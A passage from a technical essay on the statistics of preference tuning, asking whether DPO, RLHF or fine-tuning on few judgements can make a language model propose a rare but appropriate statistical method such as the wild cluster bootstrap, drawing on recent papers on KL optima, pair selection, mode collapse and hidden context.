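If raters split evenly between R and C, the factor in the odds formula is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 48.5 for any beta. So raters who can't tell which method is better, or who find both acceptable, leave the model's default unchanged.

The same holds for verifiable-reward training when both methods pass the check. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* and Dymetman both find that, at the optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. As beta approaches zero, the optimum becomes Dymetman's "filtered model", the reference model with invalid answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the running example, if only "something else" fails the check, R's share rises from 2% to 2.02%.

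A check that rejects only some of C's answers doesn't help much more. If half of C's answers fail and all of R's pass, removing the failures only doubles R's odds, to about 1 to 24. For R to overtake C, the check would have to reject about 98% of C's answers. The designers' choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal. At the error rates that MacKinnon and colleagues measured with nine regions, a check that allows a method to report nonexistent effects in up to 10% of trials would pass both methods and leave the odds unchanged, while one that allows up to 7% would pass only R.

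The standard objective is therefore unsuitable for raising the probability of a rare method that is only as good as the common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) rescales the rewards to get a different optimum. For the analyst with eight schools, R is the better choice, so giving both methods equal reward would be a scoring mistake.

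In practice, R's share could fall below 2%, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman built a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was valid if its first and last tokens matched, but the model could look back only one token. The ideal solution spreads its probability over the nine valid sequences. With a beta of 0.1, the trained model put 97% on the sequence 0, 0, 0, although all nine earned the same reward. Dymetman presents this as an illustration of a mechanism, and language models can look back much further, but it shows how a rare method could disappear even though every answer that used it was correct.

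### What the ideal case assumes

The odds formula assumes that the raters' shares are the true ones, as if from unlimited data, and that a single score per answer explains the preferences. It also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop well before the optimum, and Chen and colleagues found tuned models that fell far short of the formula's predictions even on pairs from their training data.

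The assumption of unlimited data matters most when only one rater has judged each pair, because q then appears to be 1 and the formula gives infinite odds. Chen and colleagues had to replace such values with numbers slightly below 1 to calculate anything. In DPO, the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so the preference data can't stop the training, and the developer usually decides when to end it.

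More data and better training would not help if the preferences don't fit a single score. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out how much this costs. They start from the log-odds of each preference, the logarithm of q/(1 − q). If every answer has a single score, the log-odds for a pair are the difference between two scores. Going around any three answers, the differences must add up to zero:

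f(1, 2) + f(2, 3) + f(3, 1) = 0

Here f(1, 2) is the log-odds that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Wills and colleagues call the left-hand side the curl of the three answers. They measure misfit with the triangle-curl, the average squared curl over randomly drawn prompts and triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the third answer recommends a newer bias correction. Let 80% of raters prefer R to C, 80% prefer C to the bias correction, and 80% prefer R to the bias correction. These preferences rank R first, C second and the bias correction third, but a single score for each answer would imply that 94% prefer R to the bias correction. The curl is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put R 0.97 points ahead of C, down from 1.39. With a beta of 0.5, R's share against C is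 then 13%, about half the 25% that the odds formula gives for this pair alone.

The result is worse when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 80% of raters prefer R to C because it is correct, 80% prefer C to the bias correction because it is familiar, and 80% prefer the bias correction to R because it is easier to explain. The best-fitting scores are then equal for all three, so R's odds stay at 1 to 48.5 even though 80% of raters preferred it to C. This would not happen if raters applied one standard throughout, or if the data set compared only R and C.

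A larger model doesn't remove the problem. Wills and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess loss, which is how far DPO's average loss lies above the lowest possible, for the best score function a network can represent. One term of the bound shrinks towards zero as the network grows deeper and wider. The other, the triangle-curl divided by 24, depends only on the raters. They also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, provided that the network's scores are capped and no preference is close to unanimous. Under those conditions, adding capacity can't bring the loss down to its minimum, because the network still gives each answer one score.

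The problem may barely affect the loss. In the example with the sensible order, if the three answers are equally likely to come up, the triangle-curl is 0.43 and the excess loss is at most 0.018. Even so, the misfit halves R's share, because dividing by beta magnifies small errors in the scores. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so nobody yet knows how large it is for specialists comparing statistical methods.

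### More probable than before, or than the rival

Even when the preferences fit, DPO's measure of success differs from the analyst's. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as how often tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other answer, compared with the reference model. They show that minimising DPO's loss maximises this accuracy when nothing restricts the predictions. But both the loss and this accuracy can improve while C remains the default.

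With a beta of 1 and 80% of raters preferring R, the optimum moves the odds of R against C from 1:48.5 to about 1:12. Contextual preference accuracy is then as high as it can be for that pair, but the model still proposes C about twelve times as often as R. The odds can also improve when both methods lose probability. If R fell from 2% to 1% and C from 97% to 20%, with the rest going to other proposals, the odds would improve to 1:20, and this would count as a success in contextual preference accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that analysts now get R, so a project has to count the methods in the tuned model's own answers.

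Wills and colleagues also give a guarantee for limited data, but it is weak for the number of judgements a specialist could produce. It has a term for network capacity, a term for triangle-curl and two terms for sampling error. The last of these depends only on the number of judgements, the cap on the scores and the desired confidence. Even if the other terms were zero, 1,000 judgements with scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence would guarantee only that contextual preference accuracy is within 60 percentage points of the best possible, whereas tossing a coin would guarantee 50. Getting within 10 points would take about 1.3 million judgements. These are worst-case bounds that don't account for what the model learned in pretraining, so a few hundred judgements could still be enough.

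## How small a set of preferences can be

How useful a few hundred judgements are depends on which answers the specialist compares. If both answers recommend cluster-robust standard errors (C), the specialist's choice between them can't show that the wild cluster bootstrap (R) would have been better.

### How many pairs compare the two methods

In the simplest procedure, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a rater picks the better one. Call the pair informative if one answer recommends R and the other C. In the running example, the chance of that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.97, or 3.9%. For 1,000 prompts, the pairs would on average fall like this:

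| The two answers recommend | R is appropriate (100 prompts) | C is appropriate (900 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| C and C | 94 | 847 |
| R and C | 4 | 35 |
| Any other combination | 2 | 18 |

A rater who judges 1,000 pairs therefore compares the two methods 39 times, and R is the right choice in only about four of those. The 941 pairs in which both answers recommend C teach the model which explanations of C read better, but not which method the analyst needs. The 35 pairs where C is right can teach the model to keep using C in such cases. But if the model doesn't learn to distinguish these cases from the ones where R is right, an accurate rater will have preferred C about nine times as often as R, and training will make R even rarer.

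A modest number of informative pairs may be enough. If 60% of raters prefer R's answer, about 100 judgements put the observed share two standard errors away from an even split, and fewer than ten judgements are needed if 80% prefer it. But collecting 100 informative pairs from cases that need R would take about 26,000 randomly sampled pairs. The share of sampled pairs that are useful is roughly twice R's probability times the share of cases that need R, which is tiny when both are low.

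### Ways of building informative pairs

The easiest remedy is to choose the prompts. If every prompt describes a study with few clusters, 39 of 1,000 sampled pairs, instead of four, compare R with C where R is right. But someone has to find or write such cases, and a set made up only of them has no examples of when not to use R.

Another remedy is to sample more answers per prompt and send only the useful pairs to the specialist, since the model's answers cost far less than her time. If each answer has a 2% chance of recommending R, the chance that at least one does is 4% with two answers, 15% with eight, 51% with 35 and 95% with 150. Someone, or another model, then has to sort the answers by method. Sampling more answers doesn't work if the chance of recommending R is only one in a million.

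Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out how much such a selection can gain. They look at how far a model trained with DPO falls short of the best possible model, measured by score minus penalty. With enough pairs, and under several technical assumptions, they prove that with high probability

shortfall ≤ (constant / n) × trace(I × Σ⁺)

Here n is the number of judged pairs. The matrix I describes how strongly each possible change to the model's parameters would alter its outputs, and Σ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each change (Σ⁺ is its inverse, where one exists). The paper also proves that, on average, no other way of learning from the same pairs can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Doubling the number of pairs halves the bound, but choosing better pairs can shrink it much more. If R's lead over C were the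 only unknown, the trace would be inversely proportional to the share of informative pairs, so 39 informative pairs would give the same bound as 1,000 random ones. If the candidate answers are all near-duplicates, no number of comparisons will reveal the lead.

In the simulations, the starting probabilities were very uneven and the scores were close together. Drawing pairs according to the model's own probabilities, as happens when raters judge whatever the model writes, worked badly and hardly improved with more judgements. Drawing pairs uniformly worked better, and choosing them by the formula worked best.

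Han and colleagues then used only 175 preference pairs to train GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. In one version they picked the 175 pairs from 1,000 prompts, and in the other they picked one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Both selections produced more positive reviews than unselected pairs did at the same distance from the reference model. This is decent evidence that a few hundred pairs can change some behaviours. However, a sentiment classifier will score almost any two reviews differently, whereas only one pair in 26 differs in its choice between R and C.

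The ideal selection depends on the tuned model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues use the reference model instead. They justify this by noting that the penalty keeps the two models close, and their guarantee weakens as the distance between them grows. This is a problem for rare methods, because raising R from 2% to most of the answers requires a large distance. Careful selection also doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers during training, and found random selection hard to beat. Active selection should help more where informative pairs are scarce, but that is a guess until someone tries it on a rare method.

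The most direct remedy is to have the specialist write the answer recommending R and pair it with the model's usual answer recommending C. 100 prompts then give 100 useful comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports spending the effort on the preferred answers, because it found that DPO's results depended mainly on their quality and much less on the quality of the rejected answers.

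Having a specialist write the preferred answer takes hours, and the two texts then differ in more than their method. If the specialist is terse and the model is chatty, training may teach the model to be terse. Results with such pairs are mixed. According to *DCRM* (2025), a method called SPIN succeeded with the model's own outputs as the rejected answers, while other researchers reported disappointing results from data of this kind. A compromise is to tell the model to use R, have the specialist correct its draft, and pair the corrected draft with the model's default answer. The two texts would then have much the same style, if the model can write a draft worth correcting.

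### What small data sets have done

In 2023, LIMA (short for "Less Is More for Alignment") popularized the idea that a small, carefully curated data set can make a model follow instructions well, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* cites it for this hypothesis. LIMA used SFT, without preferences. Pretraining data already includes many questions with helpful answers, so such a set may only need to show which of the model's existing styles to use. Every example in the set shows that style, but very few would involve the choice between R and C.

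In 2025, researchers went further and reported substantial gains in mathematics from verifiable-reward training on a single problem. The model attempts the problem many times and an automatic check marks each attempt, so the training still uses a great many judgements. Automatic marking takes almost no effort, but a specialist can't mark thousands of attempts at the eight-schools question.

Few studies vary the number of preference pairs at this scale, and one is discouraging. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to improve a model that completes sonnets. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short strings of characters a completion shares with the original poem.

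| Preference pairs | Where they came from | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | The sonnets already used for SFT | 0.19 |
| 65 | New prompts | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 prompts, with several rejected answers each | None |

The gains are so small that they may be noise. In the last row, five times as many pairs from the same number of prompts didn't help at all. The paper attributes this to the small model and the small data set. The scoring also suits our question poorly, because a good line earns little if it differs from Shakespeare's. But the last row fits the arithmetic above, in which an extra pair helps only if it adds something the others lack. This suggests that the specialist would do better to write about a hundred different studies with few clusters than to rate many answers about ten.

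Preference data sets of the same size can differ a lot in value. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs, by how far apart a language model had scored the two answers. They trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups. Results were best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap of less than one point. The pairs with narrow gaps were still of some use, because training the model to imitate their preferred answers worked better than applying DPO to them.

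Two answers can have a wide gap in score without differing in method. A clear answer may score far above a muddled one when both recommend C, but comparing them gives no information about R. Conversely, a scorer who knows little statistics may rate a correct answer recommending R only slightly above a well-written one recommending C. The specialist needs pairs in which the answers recommend different methods and she is confident which answer is better.

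In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference sets and combined the best parts of each. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single set and beat it on the main benchmarks. This shows that curation can replace some volume, but the mixture still contained far more pairs than a specialist could judge.

Their comparison also includes a set of only programming pairs, which is closer to what a specialist would produce. Tuning on it raised a Llama model's score on a standard programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 and a Qwen model's from 72.7 to 84.5. But the Llama model's score on a reasoning test fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while the Qwen model's stayed at about 59. So a narrow set can improve the skill it covers and may damage others, depending on the model. A project on clustered data should also check the tuned model's answers to unrelated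 questions.

None of these studies counted how often a model chose a rare method. The third premise, that few judgements suffice, therefore rests on results for sentiment, style and general quality. How well the change carries over to new cases with few clusters is a separate question.

### Why contrast works faster than imitation

A specialist who has written 100 good answers recommending R could skip the comparisons and train the model to imitate them. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that lowering the probability of rejected answers, as DPO does, and training on new samples from the model itself each usually work better than imitation. Both helped most when good answers were improbable to begin with, as is the case for R, which has a probability of 2%.

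Imitation is slow partly because it also makes wrong answers more probable. When Tajwar and colleagues trained models only on preferred answers, the rejected answers also became more probable, probably because the two have so much in common. An answer recommending R and one recommending C both explain that pupils in the same school resemble each other, and both probably contain similar code. If imitation makes the answer recommending R ten times as probable and the one recommending C eight times as probable, R's answer gains only 25% relative to C's. A loss that also lowers the probability of C's answer cancels much of the effect on the text the two share, so training acts mainly on the parts that differ.

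To test this, the researchers rewarded a language model for short answers, which it seldom wrote. DPO shortened the answers much more than imitation did. When they rewarded answers of average length, the two methods did about equally well because the model needed little change. With real preference data, DPO also raised Mistral-7B's average score much more than imitating the preferred answers did.

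Fresh samples also help because more of the pairs become informative as the model improves. In a set of pairs sampled before training, 3.9% are informative, however long training lasts. If the model keeps writing new pairs during training, that share rises to about 18% once R reaches 10%, and to 41% once R reaches 30%. In the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, a reward model trained on the original preferences scored the new answers, so people didn't have to judge them. Training on fresher samples shortened the answers sooner in the short-answer task but made little difference when the target was the average length. However, the reward model has to score R above C in the right cases after training on only a few examples of each, and preference tuning will amplify any mistake it makes.

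Making C less probable doesn't guarantee that R becomes more probable. When Tajwar and colleagues applied DPO to the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, and the freed probability went to answers that nobody had rated. With Mistral-7B, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less so. They think this is because the answers in the larger model's pairs differed more clearly. In a simplified simulation, the preferred answers became more probable when there were few prompts and less probable when there were many, which is mildly encouraging for a small project.

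Pang and colleagues likewise link the joint fall in probability to pairs of very similar answers. This is in tension with keeping the specialist's text close to the model's in style. The model may learn the style if the texts differ too much, but both texts may lose probability if they are too similar. It is sensible to keep the tone and length alike but make the recommendation and its reasons plainly different.

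### How much imitation it takes to restore variety

Imitation still has the attraction of needing no comparisons, and there is better evidence on how its effect depends on the amount of data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used SFT on human answers and measured whether the model's answers became as varied as people's. Their measure starts from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

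collision(p) = sum of p(a)² over all possible answers a

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower ratio means too much variety. In the running example, the model's collision probability for the choice of method is 0.97² + 0.02² + 0.01², or 0.94. If 70% of analysts with eight schools use C and 30% use R, the analysts' collision probability is 0.58, and the ratio is 1.6.

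The ratio doesn't depend on which method is common. A model that proposed R 97% of the time and C 2% of the time would also have a ratio of 1.6, though the specialist would much prefer that model.

Skobelev and colleagues show where a wrong ratio comes from. Imagine repeating the fine-tuning many times with new samples of data. The average ratio is then

expected ratio = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / collision(target)

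Variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs. Bias is the average fitted probability of each answer minus its target probability. Alignment is twice the sum, over all answers, of target probability times bias. It is positive when the model gives too much probability to answers that are already common. Variance and squared bias can only raise the ratio, but alignment can raise or lower it.

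If the target is the 70/30 analysts, and the fitted models propose C 80% of the time on average with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, then the variance is 0.02, the squared bias 0.02 and the alignment 0.08. The expected ratio is therefore 1 + 0.12/0.58, or 1.21. If the models proposed C 60% of the time on average, with the same standard deviation, the alignment would be −0.08 and the ratio 0.93. So fine-tuning on limited data has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence. Here the KL divergence is the amount by which the model's expected loss on human answers exceeds the lowest possible loss, so a model that imitates people well enough must be about as varied as they are.

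They tested the decomposition on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 data sizes for each language. In one language, the models had first learned to favour a few common tokens. After fine-tuning on only 500 sequences, the average ratio was about 4.5, and variance between runs was the largest cause. Each model had become overconfident in ways that depended on its particular sample. In a small project, the model may likewise pick up the quirks of the hundred examples it is trained on.

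The main experiment used three large opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies from the United States, and the World Values Survey. The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters to answer as a member of a given demographic group. They trained each model on samples ranging from about ten answers to the full set, which for the GSS was 4.7 million. They then repeated the experiment on CodeNet, a collection of programming problems with human solutions, drawing on almost 1.8 million accepted Python submissions. Whole programs are almost never identical, so for CodeNet they measured how similar two programs are in structure instead of looking for exact matches. The table gives the median collision ratios.

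| Model | GSS, before | GSS, highest after any fine-tuning | GSS, all data | CodeNet, before | CodeNet, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

The results for the other two surveys look similar. With very few examples, the three models that started out too uniform stayed near their original ratios, while Qwen3.5-2B, which started with about the right variety, got much worse before it recovered. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey if training stopped early. The models also came closer to people's actual choices. Matching a group's answers would have required moving a median of 32 to 76% of the probability before fine-tuning,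 depending on the model and survey, and 6 to 11% after fine-tuning on all the data.

Three thousand is small here, since the GSS evaluation alone covers 18,270 combinations of question and group. The models must have applied what they learned from some combinations to others. But they could have brought the ratio near 1 partly by becoming less certain everywhere, without learning which answer each group prefers.

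The CodeNet results are weaker evidence because the models used different default settings for generating text and the comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax. Before fine-tuning, only 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's programs were valid. Structure is also an imprecise measure of method, since two programs can be structured differently but use the same algorithm.

For a table of counts, where nothing carries over between contexts, Skobelev and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected ratio, 1 + (N − 1)/n, where N is the effective number of answers in the target (one divided by its collision probability) and n is the number of examples for that context. For the 70/30 analysts, N is 1.72, so the ratio is 1.36 with two examples and 1.07 with ten. The formula doesn't hold for a neural network, which shares what it learns between contexts, but it shows why the total size of a data set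 can mislead. A million examples add nothing to n for the analyst with eight schools if none of them involves someone with few clusters.

This analysis takes human frequency as the target for imitation, so a perfect imitator would have a collision ratio of 1 and still repeat the analysts' mistakes. Imitating specialists would be better, and perhaps easier. Specialists who always choose R in such cases have an N of 1, so the formula gives the right ratio from the first example.

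The results also don't show how many preferences a model needs. Skobelev and colleagues point out that preference tuning has a source of error that imitation lacks. More data can bring the tuned model closer to the optimum of its training objective, but that optimum may not match the target. If beta is large, R could stay rare even with a million informative pairs.

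## Learning when the rare method applies

Suppose a specialist writes 100 preference pairs, all about studies with few clusters, and prefers the wild cluster bootstrap (R) in every one. A model can fit these judgements perfectly by proposing R to everyone, including an analyst whose data has 800 schools as clusters. The fourth premise is that the model learns when to propose R, as well as to propose it more often.

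### Raising R everywhere, or only where it fits

Tuning can raise R's probability equally on every prompt of this kind (a uniform shift) or mainly where R is appropriate (a conditional shift). In the running example, the untuned model makes the specialist's choice 87.5% of the time. A uniform shift that takes R to 50% and leaves cluster-robust standard errors (C) with 49% lowers this to 49.1%, because nine in ten analysts needed C. If a conditional shift instead takes R to 60% in studies with few clusters and to 5% elsewhere, where C keeps 94%, the model makes the specialist's choice 90.6% of the time.

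Ordinary cases are so much more common that using the rare method in even a small share of them can outweigh the gains from tuning. If R reaches 60% when there are few clusters but exceeds about 8.4% elsewhere, the tuned model is right less often than the untuned one.

These scores weight all errors equally. To reflect that some errors are more serious than others, suppose that R is worth 0.9 in every case, losing 0.1 because it takes more work. C is worth 1 in ordinary cases and −5 in cases with few clusters, where it risks a false finding. Other methods are worth 0. Under the conditional shift, C still has a 39% share in the cases with few clusters.

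| Policy | R with few clusters | R elsewhere | Appropriate proposals per 1,000 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2% | 2% | 875 | 0.41 |
| Uniform shift | 50% | 50% | 491 | 0.65 |
| Conditional shift | 60% | 5% | 906 | 0.75 |
| Always R | 100% | 100% | 100 | 0.90 |
| Always the specialist's choice | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The uniform shift now beats no shift. Always proposing R beats the conditional shift, even though it matches the specialist only one time in ten. With these values, wrongly using C loses 5.9 and wrongly using R loses 0.1. Learning exactly when to use R would add only 0.09 to the value of always using it, which fits MacKinnon and colleagues' advice to run the bootstrap almost always.

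The fourth premise therefore matters most when needless use of the rare method does serious harm. Recommending Rust to a team that knows only Python could delay its work by months, so a model that learned to recommend Rust everywhere would do a lot of damage. For the bootstrap, the more serious problem may be that the training data don't include the stakes.

### What a comparison leaves out

An accurate specialist prefers C to R on nine typical requests in ten, although R's average value is 0.9 and C's is 0.4 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5). If the model treats all these requests alike, R's odds fall from 1:48.5 to 1:436 with a beta of 1, and the model almost never uses R with a beta of 0.1.

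Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this problem has no general solution if the data record only which answer is better. For example, suppose model 1 is better on a medical prompt and model 2 is better on a spelling prompt. One developer cares mostly about medicine and another mostly about spelling, but they agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical labels. An algorithm that uses only these labels must give both developers the same model, however many labels they collect, so one of them will get the wrong model.

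The Bradley–Terry model doesn't reliably measure how much better one answer is than another, because it infers this from the share of raters who agree. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get about the same score.

In the running example, Bradley–Terry would work only if raters made mistakes more often when the methods were closer in value, at the rates the model assumes. If the values above were the hidden scores, raters would choose R 99.7% of the time when there are few clusters, but C only 52.5% of the time otherwise, because its advantage is so small. R would then win about 53% of all comparisons. The choices of a careful specialist who always notices C's slight advantage would show less about how much the choice of method matters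 than the choices of these erratic raters.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Training then minimises

loss = (β × [log(π(y′) / πref(y′)) − log(π(y) / πref(y))] − amount)²

where the amount is what the rater would pay to get y′ instead of y. Suppose the specialist would pay 5.9 for R over C with few clusters and 0.1 for C over R elsewhere. Even a model that can't distinguish the cases would then learn the average lead, which is 0.5 in favour of R. With a beta of 0.1, R's odds would rise from 1:48.5 to about 3:1.

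In a test of the idea, five people stated amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, which they reported took 6 to 10% longer than picking a winner. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

They then trained Mistral-7B on the data in the usual way. The version trained on amounts and the version trained with DPO favoured the preferred answer equally often, in about 51% of held-out pairs. With each pair weighted by its stated amount, training on amounts scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style (66.7% against 55.6%). Training on amounts therefore seems to have taught the model less about style and more about substance. The gains are modest, and the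 amounts were hypothetical. But for a few hundred judgements, asking the specialist for an amount each time adds little work.

### Facts that the rater knows and the model doesn't

The model may treat different cases alike because the prompt leaves out the deciding fact. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' judgements but isn't part of the reward model's input. For example, if a rater knows that the study has eight schools but the input mentions only "pupils in several schools", the number of schools is hidden context.

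They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way then ranks answers by their Borda count (named after a voting rule), which here is the average probability that an answer beats another answer to the same prompt. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often. If R and C are the only answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, which C wins 0.9 to 0.1.

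One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the low-income minority and only slightly inconveniences the other users, but the preference comparisons only record that most users prefer answers without it. Preference tuning therefore teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

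Comparisons do rank answers by average value if, roughly, the hidden facts disturb every answer's value independently and in the same way, as ordinary random error might. R and C don't meet this condition, because R is always worth 0.9 while C is worth either 1 or −5. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that giving full weight to extreme values can be dangerous when those values come from a minority with extreme preferences. This is less of a worry when the minority consists of studies with few clusters and one specialist sets the values.

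They also propose detecting the problem by training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In a small artificial test, the predicted ranges were wide for exactly the options whose value depended on a hidden coin toss. If the range for C were wide, a developer would know to look for a missing fact. A specialist who writes the prompts herself can solve the problem more simply by stating the number of schools in each prompt.

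### Routing queries to capabilities

Stating the fact helps only if the model uses it. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, analyse models that can't tell all the relevant cases apart. In their simplified picture, a pretrained model has a fixed set of capabilities, which could include answering with R and answering with C. The model maps each query to one of a limited number of internal representations, which determines the capability it uses, possibly with some randomness. Training after pretraining can change this routing, both which queries share a representation and which capability each representation leads to, but it can't add capabilities.

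If studies with few clusters and studies with many end up with the same representation, they get the same mix of methods. Training then has to choose a compromise, and comparisons can lead it to a bad one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with three queries that the model can't distinguish and three capabilities. The following values fit their example:

| Capability | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
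|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Narrow B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

For each query, the best capability gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none. The all-rounder has the highest total value, but it never comes first and loses to Narrow A on two of the three queries. RLHF ranks by Borda count here, so it selects Narrow A. Similarly, R comes a close second on most requests and never fails badly, at least with the values assumed above.

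Their main theorem extends this to any model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For each such combination, there is some set of values for which the tuned model falls short of the best model that training could have reached, by a factor of at least

constant × min(√S, N / (√(N × (F + Z)) + Z))

Here S is the number of capabilities, N the number of queries and Z the number of representations. F is the logarithm of the number of ways the model could assign queries to representations. When N is much larger than the other quantities, only the square root of S remains. The theorem holds even if the algorithm can choose which comparisons to request, the number of comparisons is unlimited and all are correct. It also holds even if all values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each query.

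If we ignore the constant, the expression on the right is about 22 for a million queries with F and Z both equal to 1,000. The shortfall can then grow with the number of capabilities until there are nearly 500 of them. If there are instead as many representations as queries, the expression falls below 1 and the bound is uninformative.

The proof constructs a bad case by randomly dividing the queries into groups, each with a different best capability. There are far more queries than representations, so every representation contains a mixture of groups. For each representation, the proof picks a capability that the trained model seldom uses there and makes it very valuable for the group it suits best, while the choice of capability matters little for the other groups. These values are consistent with the comparisons the algorithm received, but so are many others, and the algorithm could not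 determine which were right.

Raters' random errors could help identify the missing values, as in the 53% calculation above, but only if the chance of an error depends on the stakes in a known way. Zhao and colleagues show this with a variant of Bradley–Terry in which the chance of preferring an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. Raters then choose an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.1 just as often as one worth 0.009 over one worth 0.001. Their comparisons identify the ratio of values within a query but not which queries matter more, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to S.

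They suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one answer is much better. In the running example, the specialist would then call a tie in ordinary cases and choose R when there are few clusters, so R would win every comparison that has a winner. This would teach the model to use R everywhere, which is fine under the values assumed here but would be bad if the method did serious harm when misapplied. They also cite a result from voting theory that asking for a small number of actual values keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. The number needed grows with the square of the logarithm of S.

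### How well the routing picture fits real models

The theorem covers the worst case, and the analyst's case is much easier. The proof groups queries at random, so the queries that need the same capability share no feature that a model could recognise. Studies with few clusters can be recognised by their small number of clusters, which the prompt often states. Once a model separates these studies from the rest, comparisons are sufficient, because the better method wins within each group and no trade-off between groups remains.

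Models can use some facts of this kind, as the coding agents did when they followed a project's existing code instead of their own defaults. But models often erred on the altered medical cases, which suggests that they can miss subtler facts.

Some evidence also suggests that training on one prompt affects others in unwanted ways. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern, but inconsistent labels could too.

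Zhao and colleagues think their theory explains why preference tuning has done little for reasoning. They treat backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or restart its work, as an all-rounder that prevents errors on some problems and wastes time on others. They took Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers to mathematics and logic problems and paired those that backtracked with those that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in 52 to 94% of pairs, depending on the problems and the instructions. When they compared only the shortest answers of each kind, to reduce the effect of length, the range was 56 to 78%.

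This shows that a useful habit can lose most comparisons in which it isn't needed. However, the researchers paired only correct answers, which left out the problems where backtracking would have won by getting the answer right. The experiment therefore can't show how answers with and without backtracking would compare on a normal sample of problems. It also used a language model as the rater.

The claim that training adds no capabilities is also an idealisation, though this matters less here. If training could add some, the model might learn to distinguish the cases better, which would help R.

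### Preference tuning under domain shift

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether learned preferences carry over to new cases by training models in one domain and testing them in another. They compared five preference-tuning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In one task, they trained the models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. In the other, they trained the models to answer questions from an engineering forum and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. GPT-5-nano judged each output against one from the data set, and the win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the model won.

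The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on summaries when all the training used Reddit posts. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
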